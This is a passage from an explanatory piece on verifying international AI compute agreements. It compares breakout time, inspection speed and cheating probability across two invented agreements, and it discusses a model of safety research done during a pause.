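Inspectors can say how large a violation they can rule out without knowing how much compute is dangerous, but governments need some idea of the dangerous amount to judge whether that limit is low enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers monitoring aimed at thousands of chips running for several months. A violation using 5,000 H100e for three months would provide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3% of the example run. If 3% were enough to develop a dangerous capability, the monitoring could work as designed and still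 not prevent a violator from developing one.

Governments could also estimate the chance that someone cheats successfully during the agreement's life. If a party attempts a breakout with probability a each year, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in T years is

1 − (1 − a × s)ᵀ.

The table applies this to two invented agreements, with a response time of four months and a 5% chance of an attempt each year.

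| | Strict chip limits, weak inspections | Looser chip limits, strong inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 18 months | 11 months |
| Average wait for proof | 24 months | 6 months |
| Chance of stopping an attempt in time | 44% | 69% |
| Chance of a successful breakout within ten years | 25% | 15% |

The agreement with the shorter breakout time is safer because its inspectors find cheating so much sooner. Ranking the two by breakout time alone would put them in the wrong order. The probability of success is closer to what governments want to know, but estimating it requires guessing how often others will try to cheat. Stronger inspections would probably also deter some attempts, which would widen the gap between the two agreements.

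Neither breakout time nor detection time shows whether the parties use the time they gain. In Gan's model, safety research is a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger of every later AI model. A year of research at the normal rate multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36, and two years by about 0.13. This benefit would remain even if the agreement collapsed, so a pause with a short breakout time could still be worthwhile if it held for a year or two.

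Gan set the rate of learning at 0.36 so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's example, so the rate is not evidence that safety research works this well. In practice, governments would have to judge progress by results, such as whether developers had become better at predicting what a new model could do or at detecting when it deceived them. Counting researchers or money spent would be easier, but it would measure effort and not whether safety had improved.
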